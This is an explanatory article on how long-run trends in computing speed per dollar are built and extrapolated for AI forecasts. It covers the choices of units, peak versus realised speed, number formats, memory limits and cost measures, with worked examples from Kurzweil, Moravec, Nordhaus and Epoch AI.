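# Extrapolating computing-power trends: what calculations per second per dollar can and cannot show

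## What a computing-power trend line is

A computing-power trend line shows how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys each year. Economists use these lines to measure productivity. AI forecasters use them more ambitiously. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, look for the year in which a cheap computer will match it, and build a timetable for AI around that year.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to the personal computers of the late 1990s. Each dot is one machine. The horizontal axis shows the machine's year, and the vertical axis shows how many instructions per second it provided per $1,000 of its price, in constant dollars.

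On an ordinary axis, nearly all of these dots would lie along the bottom, because the newest machines delivered trillions of times more speed per dollar than the oldest. Kurzweil used a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 1,000 is the same as from 1,000 to a million. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year (an exponential trend) makes a straight line on such an axis, and a larger factor makes the line steeper. If the line bends upward, the yearly factor is rising. Kurzweil's dots bend upward because, by his calculation, the speed that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

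The slope of a trend line depends on the scale of the axis, so comparing two such charts requires checking the axis labels first. On the version that Kurzweil showed at a live event for *Transcendent Man*, each division multiplies by 100,000. On an investor's extension of his chart, *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), each division multiplies by 100. The scale also makes large errors look small. If each division is a factor of 1,000, a dot that is ten times too high sits only a third of a division out of place. At the growth rates of recent decades, a tenfold error corresponds to about five to ten years of growth.

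### The people behind the long series

Kurzweil built partly on the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of about 150 machines made between 1900 and 1997. He wanted to know when robots with humanlike abilities would become affordable.

Kurzweil used the curve to argue that technological change as a whole is speeding up and that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence.

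In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them with a clerk working by hand. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power.

The three series share some data, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The source list for a later printing of Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data file, and Nordhaus took some of his figures for hand calculation from Moravec.

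### Units and rates

An operation is one elementary step of a calculation, such as adding two numbers. Engineers rated older computers in MIPS, millions of machine instructions per second. For a single kind of instruction, Nordhaus calculates MIPS as the processor's clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, and then by a million. A processor that completes 100 million clock cycles per second and needs two per instruction runs at 50 MIPS. For AI chips, the usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which are operations on numbers with a fractional part.

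Price-performance is computing speed divided by cost. A chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s and costs $20,000 has a price-performance of 5 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks price-performance for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that came to dominate AI work. Because FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour, price-performance does not account for how many years a machine will run.

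Growth in price-performance is usually so fast that people describe it by doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles at its current rate, or by the time it takes to gain an order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten. Both follow from the yearly growth factor *g*. After *t* years the quantity has multiplied by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2, and then to 10, gives:

- doubling time = ln 2 / ln *g*
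- tenfold time = ln 10 / ln *g* = 3.32 × doubling time

If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.37 each year, its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that of 1.37, or 0.693 / 0.315, which is 2.2 years. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, or 7.3 years.

Studies report these rates in different forms that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. That is 49 percent a year as an arithmetic percentage. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399, which an economist may write as 39.9 percent a year, and the base-10 logarithm is 0.17, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. All three describe the same growth, a doubling every 1.7 years.

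| Yearly factor | Arithmetic rate | Natural-log rate | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 26% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 1.37 | 37% | 31.5% | 0.14 | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.41 | 41% | 34.7% | 0.15 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.49 | 49% | 39.9% | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.00 | 100% | 69.3% | 0.30 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |

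Growth rates are also easy to misread when they are stated as falling costs. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, the price of a given amount falls by 33 percent a year, which sounds much slower than 49 percent growth. Nordhaus avoids this problem by using natural logarithms throughout, but his readers then have to convert his figures. He reports that the cost of computing fell 74.2 percent a year between the 1980s and the 1990s, which in his convention means that a dollar bought 2.1 times as much each year. A reader who took 74.2 percent for ordinary percentage growth would get 1.74 times instead, and over ten years the two results differ by a factor of more than six.

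A doubling time is also an average over the period the analyst fitted, and progress within that period can be uneven. Epoch AI fitted its 49 percent trend line to twelve quarters of chip sales. Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

### Moore's law, chip speed and price-performance

Gordon Moore's original claim was narrower than the set of trends people often call "Moore's law". Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but eventually defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some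 number of components per circuit therefore gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling every year, expected the doubling to last at least another ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

Moore's forecast held up, although he based it on very little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real data points on Moore's graph (8, 16, 32 and 64 components), plus a single component for 1959, before integrated circuits existed.

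Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which left less and less unused space on the chip. Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* describes the popular figure of 18 months as a blend of his two predictions, not one he made himself.

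Neither paper forecasts computing speed. Smaller components switch faster, and Kurzweil reckoned that doubling both the number of transistors and their speed every 24 months would quadruple computing power. But a chip's speed also depends on how its designers use the transistors, and its parts improve at different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and on 32-bit numbers every 1.67 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

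If prices are rising, growth in chip speed overstates what a buyer gains per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices doubled about every five years. Chip speed that doubles every 1.43 years grows by 0.70 doublings a year, and rising prices offset 0.20 of them. That leaves 0.50 doublings a year, so price-performance doubles every two years. This is only a rough estimate, made by dividing one trend by the other.

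Kurzweil preferred speed per unit of cost to transistor counts because it includes every kind of improvement, including better ways of organising a processor's work. It also lets a chart include machines built before the transistor was invented. But the analyst then has to decide what counts as speed and cost for machines as different as a census tabulator and a personal computer.

### Five choices in every forecast

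A forecast of this type comes down to one line of arithmetic:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂ (threshold / speed that the budget buys today)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between target and current computing power is the number of doublings still needed. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec puts the personal computers of 1997, which cost a few thousand dollars, at just over 100 MIPS and the human brain at 100 million MIPS. That is roughly a millionfold gap, or about 20 doublings. (His target price of $1,000 would add one or two.) Those 20 doublings would take 20 years at one a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s; 30 years at one every 18 months, his figure for the 1980s; and 40 years at one every two years, his figure for the three decades before that. Moravec's own estimate for reaching the target was the 2020s.

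Five choices go into the calculation, and Moravec and Kurzweil made them differently.

| Choice | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | MIPS | Calculations per second |
| Cost | $1,000 of computer | $1,000 in constant dollars |
| Sample and curve | About 150 computers, continued at the pace of the late 1990s | 49 machines, with a growth rate that itself grows |
| Threshold | 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second |
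| Horizon | The 2020s, up to three decades ahead | 2023 for one brain; further dates up to 2059 |

The predicted date depends on the logarithms of the measure, the cost and the threshold, so a tenfold error in any of them moves it by 3.32 doubling times, however distant the date is. Kurzweil's threshold is 200 times Moravec's, if one of his calculations is worth one of Moravec's instructions. That difference is 7.6 doublings, which take under eight years if price-performance doubles annually and about 17 if it doubles every 2.2 years. Kurzweil was right that even large errors in the brain estimate shift his date only modestly, but he was assuming very fast growth.

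His choice of measure had a similar effect. For the years from 2000 on, he counted the simple calculations of a neural network. He assumed these were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations and estimated that the switch was equivalent to about six years of progress. For cost, Our World in Data counts the chip's purchase price but not electricity or cooling. For another series, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight.

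The doubling time depends on which machines are sampled and which curve is fitted, and any error in it changes the projected wait by the same proportion. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a Stanford talk, explains that the dots on Kurzweil's chart are the price-performance leaders of their day, which most buyers never owned. Selection matters even within a single dataset. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, finds that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers used and every 2.95 years for the best-value model of each month. Twenty doublings would take about 41 years at the first rate and 59 at the second.

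The horizon is the number of years for which the forecaster assumes the curve will keep its shape. Moore's horizon in 1965 was ten years, and at the end of them he changed the slope. Moravec's was up to three decades. Kurzweil's was 58 years, from his essay to the last date he forecast, when one cent would buy the computing power of all human brains combined.

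## What counts as a calculation

An analyst who puts a clerk, a census tabulator and an AI chip on one chart has to express all three speeds in the same unit. No unit does this well, because engineers devised each measure for the machines of their own day, and each leaves out something important about later machines.

### From addition to MIPS

The oldest measure is the time needed to add two numbers. It suited early calculators because almost every commercial machine before the Second World War did nothing but add. In 1909 the adding-machine maker Burroughs reported that a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

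Such a comparison is fair only if the numbers are equally long, and its result depends on the operator. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which an abacus champion averaged 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. He rates the champion at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation. A user at the lowest Japanese licence level was only about 10 percent faster than hand calculation.

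Addition time leaves out multiplication, memory, and the work of getting numbers into and out of the machine. Kenneth Knight brought these in with *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966), which rated 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. He studied 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs to see how often each kind of operation occurred. An early draft of Nordhaus's study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), simplifies Knight's index to:

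index ≈ 10^6 × √[(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)]

Word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. With the square root in the formula, a machine with four times the memory gets twice the rating. Nordhaus's 2007 article prints the formula without the root, so four times the memory would give four times the rating. Nordhaus found no trace of Knight's underlying data.

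Knight rated computers separately for scientific and commercial work. Between 1950 and 1962, operations per dollar grew 81 percent a year for scientific work and 87 percent for commercial work. Over twelve years, the commercial rate compounds to a growth factor nearly 50 percent larger than the scientific one, although the machines and prices are the same.

MIPS is simpler because it counts instructions regardless of what they do. But a division takes much more work than an addition, and an instruction that handles 64-bit numbers does more than one that handles 16-bit numbers. Processors with different instruction sets also need different numbers of instructions for the same job. In an editorial for *Microprocessor Report*, Michael Slater described how the industry turned to relative ratings instead. A computer rated at "10 VAX MIPS" ran ten times as fast as the VAX-11/780, a popular DEC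 minicomputer.

The usual program for measuring a computer's speed was Dhrystone, a short test from 1984. Aburto, who collected Dhrystone results, counted 1,757 passes through the program per second as 1 MIPS.

According to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, the industry believed for four years that the VAX ran at 1 MIPS, until Joel Emer of DEC measured it under a normal shared workload and got 0.5. Later VAX computers that executed 3 million instructions per second were therefore sold as 6-MIPS machines. So a MIPS figure on a long-run chart may be a count of instructions per second or a speed relative to one 1970s minicomputer, and for the VAX family the two differ by a factor of two.

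### Moravec's formula

Moravec wanted a measure that would also work for machines older than any benchmark program. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. In information theory, an outcome of probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits, so a less predictable result carries more information. In Nordhaus's 2007 version, the formula is:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

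The numerator estimates how many bits of information one operation yields. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming the machine does seven additions for every multiplication.

Nordhaus's 2002 draft, for example, lists ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1946, as having a word length of 33.2 bits (ten decimal digits), a memory of 82.5 bytes (660 bits), and speeds of 5,000 additions per second and 385 multiplications per second.

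- Information per operation: 6 + log₂(660) + 33.2 / 2 = 6 + 9.4 + 16.6 = 32.0 bits
- Average time per operation: (7 × 0.0002 + 0.0026) / 8 = 0.0005 seconds
- Power: 32.0 / 0.0005 = 64,000 bits per second

The same steps work for Nordhaus's clerk, who needs 7 seconds for an addition and 80 for a multiplication. The clerk's five-digit numbers are 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus gives hand calculation a memory of one digit, or 3.32 bits. Each operation then yields 16.0 bits and takes 16.1 seconds on average, or almost exactly 1 bit per second. By this formula, ENIAC was about 64,000 times as fast as a clerk. The ratio is about 40,000 in the 2002 draft, which uses a slightly different formula and other figures for hand calculation.

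The result depends mostly on speed. Memory enters only through its logarithm, so doubling ENIAC's memory would raise its rating by just 3 percent. The formula also leaves out software, input and output, and every operation except addition and multiplication.

Counting calculations per second gives odd results for machines that were not built for arithmetic. The tabulator of the 1890 census, one of the earliest machines on Kurzweil's chart, could only count cards, not subtract. The 2002 draft treats each card as a single 288-bit number, because a card had 288 places for holes, and rates the tabulator at nearly ten times hand calculation.

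### Nordhaus's chained series

For recent personal computers, Nordhaus relied on benchmarks from SPEC, an industry body. The benchmarks time a computer on a set of demanding programs, which in the 2000 edition included file compression, chess, image recognition and a simulation from quantum physics. These tests capture far more of what a computer does than a count of additions. However, they give every program equal weight, even those people rarely use, and SPEC replaced the set every two or three years.

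Nordhaus joined the measures into one series in which hand calculation equals 1. For the earliest devices, he converted addition times to this scale. He used Knight's index from about the Second World War to 1975, and benchmarks after that. A reference machine connects one measure to the next. The VAX-11/780, for example, counts as 1 MIPS in modern ratings and about 150 million units on Nordhaus's scale, so a machine rated at 10 MIPS gets about 1.5 billion units. For supercomputers, which engineers rate in FLOP/s, he used a rough conversion of 475 units per FLOP/s.

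An error in any of these conversions carries over to every later machine, so Nordhaus tested the end of the chain directly. On a 1.7 GHz Dell personal computer, a small program performed 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. He reports that Moravec's formula then puts the computer at 4.7 × 10^11 times hand calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 in the chained series.

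The first figure does not match the published timings. They imply an average of 0.35 billionths of a second per operation, and with about 53 bits per operation (for 256 megabytes of memory), the formula gives only 1.5 × 10^11. If the lower figure is right, the chained series is almost three times too high. But spread over the six decades since 1945, the error is less than two percentage points a year, in a series that grew about 45 percent a year.

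The test program only added and multiplied, so the result shows whether the series still follows arithmetic speed after several changes of measure. It cannot show whether the series correctly reflects the speed of compressing files or recognising images, which also depends on software and on how quickly the processor can fetch data.

Nordhaus and his collaborator Eric Weese compared two benchmarks of everyday software, WorldBench and SYSmark98, using 30 personal computers that were rated on both between December 1998 and November 1999. The two tests agreed closely on which computers were faster. But performance per dollar rose 24 percent a year on WorldBench and 38 percent on SYSmark98. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to doubling times of 2.9 and 1.8 years. The tests' publishers could not explain the difference. The data covered only eleven months, and with standard errors of about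 20 percentage points, the difference could be due to chance.

From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 52 percent a year on WorldBench and 62 percent in Nordhaus's series. Those rates amount to 180-fold and 490-fold gains over the decade, although the two samples contained different machines.

Nordhaus argues that, if anything, his series understates progress, because the tasks keep changing. If people in 1900 and 2000 had wanted only additions, the cost of their computing would have fallen about as fast as his series shows. But many tasks in modern benchmarks were impossible in 1900 at any price. An index of the price of those tasks would have fallen faster.

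In his 2002 draft, however, he doubted that the argument still held after 1990, and noted that ordinary office and home software had sped up significantly less than SPEC's scientific programs. The argument is also about how useful computers have become. A forecaster predicting when a machine will reach a certain number of operations per second needs only that count, which new uses for a computer do not raise.

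### Peak speed and realised speed

Supercomputer makers of the 1970s and 1980s sold their machines for floating-point work, so they rated them in FLOP/s. At first, each rating was for a particular program. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* describes how marketing departments soon began to quote peak speed instead, the number of operations a processor can complete per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second.

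Intel's i860 processor, announced in 1989, could complete two floating-point operations per cycle. At its planned 50 million cycles per second, that gave a peak of 100 million FLOP/s. A rival computer with an R3000 processor had a peak of about 16 million FLOP/s. The first i860 computers available for testing ran at 40 million cycles per second, and the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster than they were on the SPEC benchmarks.

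Measured speeds can also mislead if builders design for the test. The record on the TOP500 list of supercomputers rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, which Nordhaus calculated as growth of 87 percent a year. He thought builders had probably tuned their machines to the list's benchmark.

A machine with specialised hardware can have two very different speed ratings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in 1997. According to Moravec, a chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. At other tasks, it was a 1,000-MIPS machine. The two ratings differ by a factor of 3,000, or more than eleven doublings.

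AI chips are also specialised, though less narrowly. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis of AI hardware cites earlier estimates that AI training runs at 20 to 70 percent of a chip's peak speed, and common supercomputer workloads at 5 to 20 percent. In training, the share depends on model size and on how developers divide the work among chips. Most price-performance series for AI chips still use peak speed, because manufacturers publish it for every chip.

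If chips always reached the same share of their peak speed, plotting achieved speed instead of peak speed would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but the level still matters for a forecast. A machine that reaches 20 percent of its peak is 1.8 doublings behind one with the same peak that reaches 70 percent, which is about four years at a doubling time of 2.2 years. If the share falls from one generation to the next, the slope of the peak series is also too steep.

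### Number formats and matrix units

The peak speed of an AI chip depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit one about three. Neural networks often work well with 16-bit numbers, and circuits for these numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more circuits onto a chip. AI chips also have matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. These multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the kind of arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

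Among the chips that Epoch AI studied, 16-bit calculation on matrix units was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit calculation on the same chip. The factor was 13 for 8-bit numbers and 18 for 4-bit numbers. Peak 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

The growth rate changes with the format too. The table compares Nvidia's H100 with the GB200, which succeeded it about two years later. The speeds, in trillions of operations per second for one GPU, come from Epoch AI and Nvidia's specifications.

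| Format | H100 | GB200 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | 80 | 1.2× | 7.8 years |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5× | 1.5 years |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5× | 1.5 years |
| 4-bit, matrix units | 1,980 (at 8-bit speed) | 10,000 | 5.1× | 0.9 years |

The H100 has no 4-bit matrix format, so it processes 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed. Half of the GB200's 4-bit gain therefore comes from adding the 4-bit format, which Nvidia can do only once. Designers could halve the width of a 4-bit number only twice before reaching a single bit. Narrow formats also make models less accurate, so developers often train models in wider ones.

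Our World in Data uses peak 32-bit speed for every GPU in its series. This keeps the unit constant, but by this measure the GB200 is only a fifth faster than the H100, before accounting for any change in price. Our World in Data notes that modern training usually runs at lower precision and may therefore be faster than its chart shows. Nvidia's L40, at about 90 trillion FLOP/s, also ranks above the H100 on 32-bit speed, although the H100 is much faster at the work AI developers buy it for.

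Total Processing Performance is an attempt to compare chips across formats. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. For the H100, with speed again in trillions of operations per second, that gives:

- 16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840
- 8-bit: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

If a chip doubles its speed only by using half as many bits for each number, its score on this measure stays the same. Epoch AI uses this measure for the series that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

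The calculation assumes that one 16-bit operation equals two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. This understates the benefit of using fewer bits when a neural network works equally well in all three formats. It also greatly overstates what the chip can do for a program that needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, on which the H100 scores only 67 × 32, or about 2,100.

The score can also depend on which format the analyst picks. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations, which gives scores of 60,000 and 40,000. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, but Nvidia's specifications show only about an eightfold gain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

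### Memory

A processor's speed depends partly on how quickly it receives data. AI chips keep most of their data in memory outside the processor, and the rate at which they can read it is called memory bandwidth. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, or 1.65 trillion 16-bit numbers. To reach its peak of 990 trillion operations per second, it has to perform about 600 operations for each number it reads. Multiplying large matrices reuses numbers enough to make this possible, but a program that performs only one multiplication and one addition on each number would run at about a third of one percent of the chip's peak.

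Peak speed has become a worse guide to how fast memory-limited programs run. Epoch AI found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, while the memory capacity of AI chips doubled about every 4 years and their memory bandwidth about every 4.1. At those rates, peak speed would grow 20-fold in ten years but bandwidth only fivefold. A program limited by memory bandwidth would therefore speed up only fivefold.

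The gap is even wider in the newer Nvidia data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, where memory size and bandwidth took more than twice as long to double as 16-bit speed did. Narrower formats help with memory too, since a chip can read twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones.

Older forecasters had less reason to treat memory separately. In 1998 Moravec observed that memory and speed had grown in step throughout the history of computing, at about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so forecasters could expect a fast computer to have a large memory too. The H100 has much less memory relative to its speed. It has 80 billion bytes and performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which is about a thousandth of a byte for each operation per second.

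When a model is too large for one chip's memory, developers spread it over many chips, which must exchange data. This is one reason some researchers compare computers with brains by traversed edges per second, the rate at which a machine follows links through a network. Between 2011 and 2023, the bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection between chips, rose fourfold, from 32 to 128 billion bytes per second, while peak speed would have grown 37-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Nvidia's own connection carries 900 billion bytes per second on the H100, about a quarter of the rate at which the chip can read its own memory.

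Moravec had met the same obstacle in 1992, when he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He rewrote the program in half a dozen ways, but because the processors had to wait for each other's data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

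## What counts as cost

Analysts have divided computing speed by at least six kinds of cost, and each suits a different question.

| Cost | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of a chip | How fast are chips improving for the money? | Ignores the rest of the computer, electricity and years of use |
| Price of a whole computer | When can a buyer afford a machine of a given speed? | Ignores running costs and years of use |
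| Rental price per hour | What does computation cost someone who owns no hardware? | Moves with shortages and gluts |
| Full cost of ownership | What does computation cost a company that runs its own machines? | Depends on assumptions about lifetime and use |
| Energy | How much can a site with a fixed power supply compute? | Ignores the price of hardware |
| Hours of labour | When is a machine cheaper than a person? | Mixes changes in computing with changes in wages |

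One chart can mix several measures of cost. Kurzweil divides calculations per second by the price of a whole computer in his chart, but for some recent machines he has used cloud rental prices.

A whole computer can cost much more than its processor. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 a Pentium 4 chip cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. Counting only the chip's price would make the computer's calculations per second per dollar look 3.7 times as high. The gap is smaller for AI hardware, where the chips make up most of the price. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates AI chip sales, cites one estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38 percent more than the chips alone.

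Large systems can carry a much bigger premium. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002, or about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. Nordhaus calculates that this was 34 times the price per FLOP/s of a Dell personal computer in 2004. Two years of progress at the rate he measured for that period explain a factor of about three, so the supercomputer was still about ten times as expensive for the same speed.

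### From purchase price to cost per operation

A purchase price buys years of computation, so an analyst who wants the cost of a single operation has to spread the price over the machine's working life. Nordhaus used a standard formula from economics, the user cost of capital:

cost per hour = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) / hours of use per year

The interest rate is what the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, and the depreciation rate is the share of the machine's value that disappears each year. Nordhaus set interest at 10 percent a year after inflation and depreciation at 10 percent a year, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, roughly the hours of a full-time office job. An hour of use then costs one ten-thousandth of the purchase price, or about 8 cents for the $809 Dell. He added operating costs, which were a large part of the total for many older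 machines.

These assumptions suit an office computer better than an AI chip. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's GB300, the chip AI buyers spent the most on in late 2025. Epoch AI puts its price at $38,000 to $49,000, and reported prices for complete racks imply $42,000 to $55,000 per chip. The data-centre column assumes that the hardware lasts about four years (Epoch AI's likely range is three to six), that it runs for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

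| | Nordhaus's assumptions | Data-centre assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price per chip | $43,000 (chip only) | $50,000 (share of a rack) |
| Interest and depreciation | 10% + 10% | 10% + 25% |
| Hours of use a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Hardware cost per hour | $4.30 | $2.19 |
| Electricity per hour | Not included | $0.17 |
| Total per hour | $4.30 | $2.36 |
| Cost of 10^18 operations | 24 cents | 13 cents |

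The last row uses the GB300's peak speed of 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.8 × 10^19 per hour. The two results differ by a factor of 1.8, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 1.7 years. Hours of use have the largest effect. Raising them alone from 2,000 to 8,000 would cut Nordhaus's $4.30 to $1.08. If the chip reaches only 40 percent of its peak speed, both costs per operation rise by a factor of 2.5.

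A constant error in the depreciation rate or the hours of use shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if owners used their machines 2,000 hours a year in 1990 and 8,000 in 2025, a series calculated with 2,000 hours throughout leaves out a fourfold fall in cost.

Renting costs considerably more than the figure in the data-centre column. Akash Network (2026), a company that sells cloud computing, gives a median on-demand price of $7.98 per hour in August 2026 for the B300, a close relative of the GB300. That is over three times the $2.36 in the table. The rental price also has to cover buildings, cooling, staff, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the owner's profit.

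### Computation per unit of energy

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Because a watt is one joule per second, this equals operations per second divided by power in watts. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 GB300 chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by everything else in the cluster, or about 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at peak speed.

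Electricity makes up only 7 percent of the hourly cost in the data-centre example, so doubling its price would raise the cost per operation by only about 7 percent. But a company that cannot get more power can add computation only by installing machines that perform more operations per joule. SemiAnalysis describes the largest rental contracts by their power, at 50 or 100 megawatts. Operations per joule is also the natural measure for estimating when physical limits on energy use will slow progress.

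### Prices and wages

A dollar bought far more in 1850 than in 2006, so any long series has to convert old dollars into new ones using an index called a deflator. Most studies use a price index, which tracks the cost of a broad range of goods. Nordhaus also used wages.

Nordhaus finds that from 1850 to 2006, computation became 7.1 trillion times cheaper relative to prices and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. The two figures describe the same machines but differ by a factor of ten because wages rose faster than prices. At one computation per second, a clerk needs 278 hours for a million computations, and Nordhaus values that work at $458 in 2006 prices, or $1.65 an hour. His costs for the typical computer of 2000 to 2006 imply a wage of about $16.60 an hour, so an hour of work bought ten times as many goods at the end of the period as at the start.

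Nordhaus gives two reasons for dividing the price of computing by wages. The result measures the cost of computing relative to labour, the main alternative way to get calculations done. Also, a general price index already includes computers, so dividing by it would partly divide the price of computing by itself.

The choice between prices and wages matters much less over short periods. In Nordhaus's logarithmic rates, the cost of computing fell 19.1 percent a year relative to prices and 20.6 percent relative to wages. Over ten years the difference compounds to 16 percent, much less than one doubling. Prices are better for predicting when a $1,000 computer will reach a certain speed, and wages are better for predicting when a computer will do a job more cheaply than a worker.

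### Hedonic price indexes

Official statisticians face a harder problem than inflation, because the computers on sale this year are not the ones on sale last year. They deal with it through hedonic regression, a method that economists first applied to cars in 1939. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, an article on a software-engineering blog, explains the idea. The analyst collects the prices of many machines and estimates how much each characteristic adds to the price. A typical equation is:

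ln(price) = year effect + a × ln(speed) + b × ln(memory) + c × ln(disk size) + …

The year effect shows how the price of a machine with the same characteristics would have changed. The average price of a microcomputer was about the same in 2002 as in 1976, according to the article, but the later machines were much better. A hedonic index treats that improvement as a fall in price. For mainframes, the economist Robert Gordon found that the adjusted price fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983.

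Hedonic indexes for computers have generally fallen more slowly than Nordhaus's cost of computing. He compared the two after removing general inflation. The rates below are logarithmic, and the last column shows how long it took for a dollar to buy twice as much.

| Index | Period | Real price decline a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% | 3.9 years |
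| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% | 2.4 years |
| Official, personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 31.2% | 2.2 years |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% | 1.9 years |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% | 1.8 years |
| Nordhaus, cost of computing | 1969–2005 | 50.7% | 1.4 years |
| Nordhaus, cost of computing | 1990–2002 | 57.5% | 1.2 years |

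Over ten years, the slowest of these rates gives a sixfold gain and the fastest a gain of more than 300-fold.

Nordhaus offers two explanations. One is that government indexes are based on the parts inside a computer, while he measured the cost of completing a task. An official regression designed in 1999 for desktop computers included clock speed, memory, disk size, speakers and a fax modem, but no benchmark of how fast the machine ran programs. If the prices of the parts do not reflect what they add to performance, the index misses some of the improvement.

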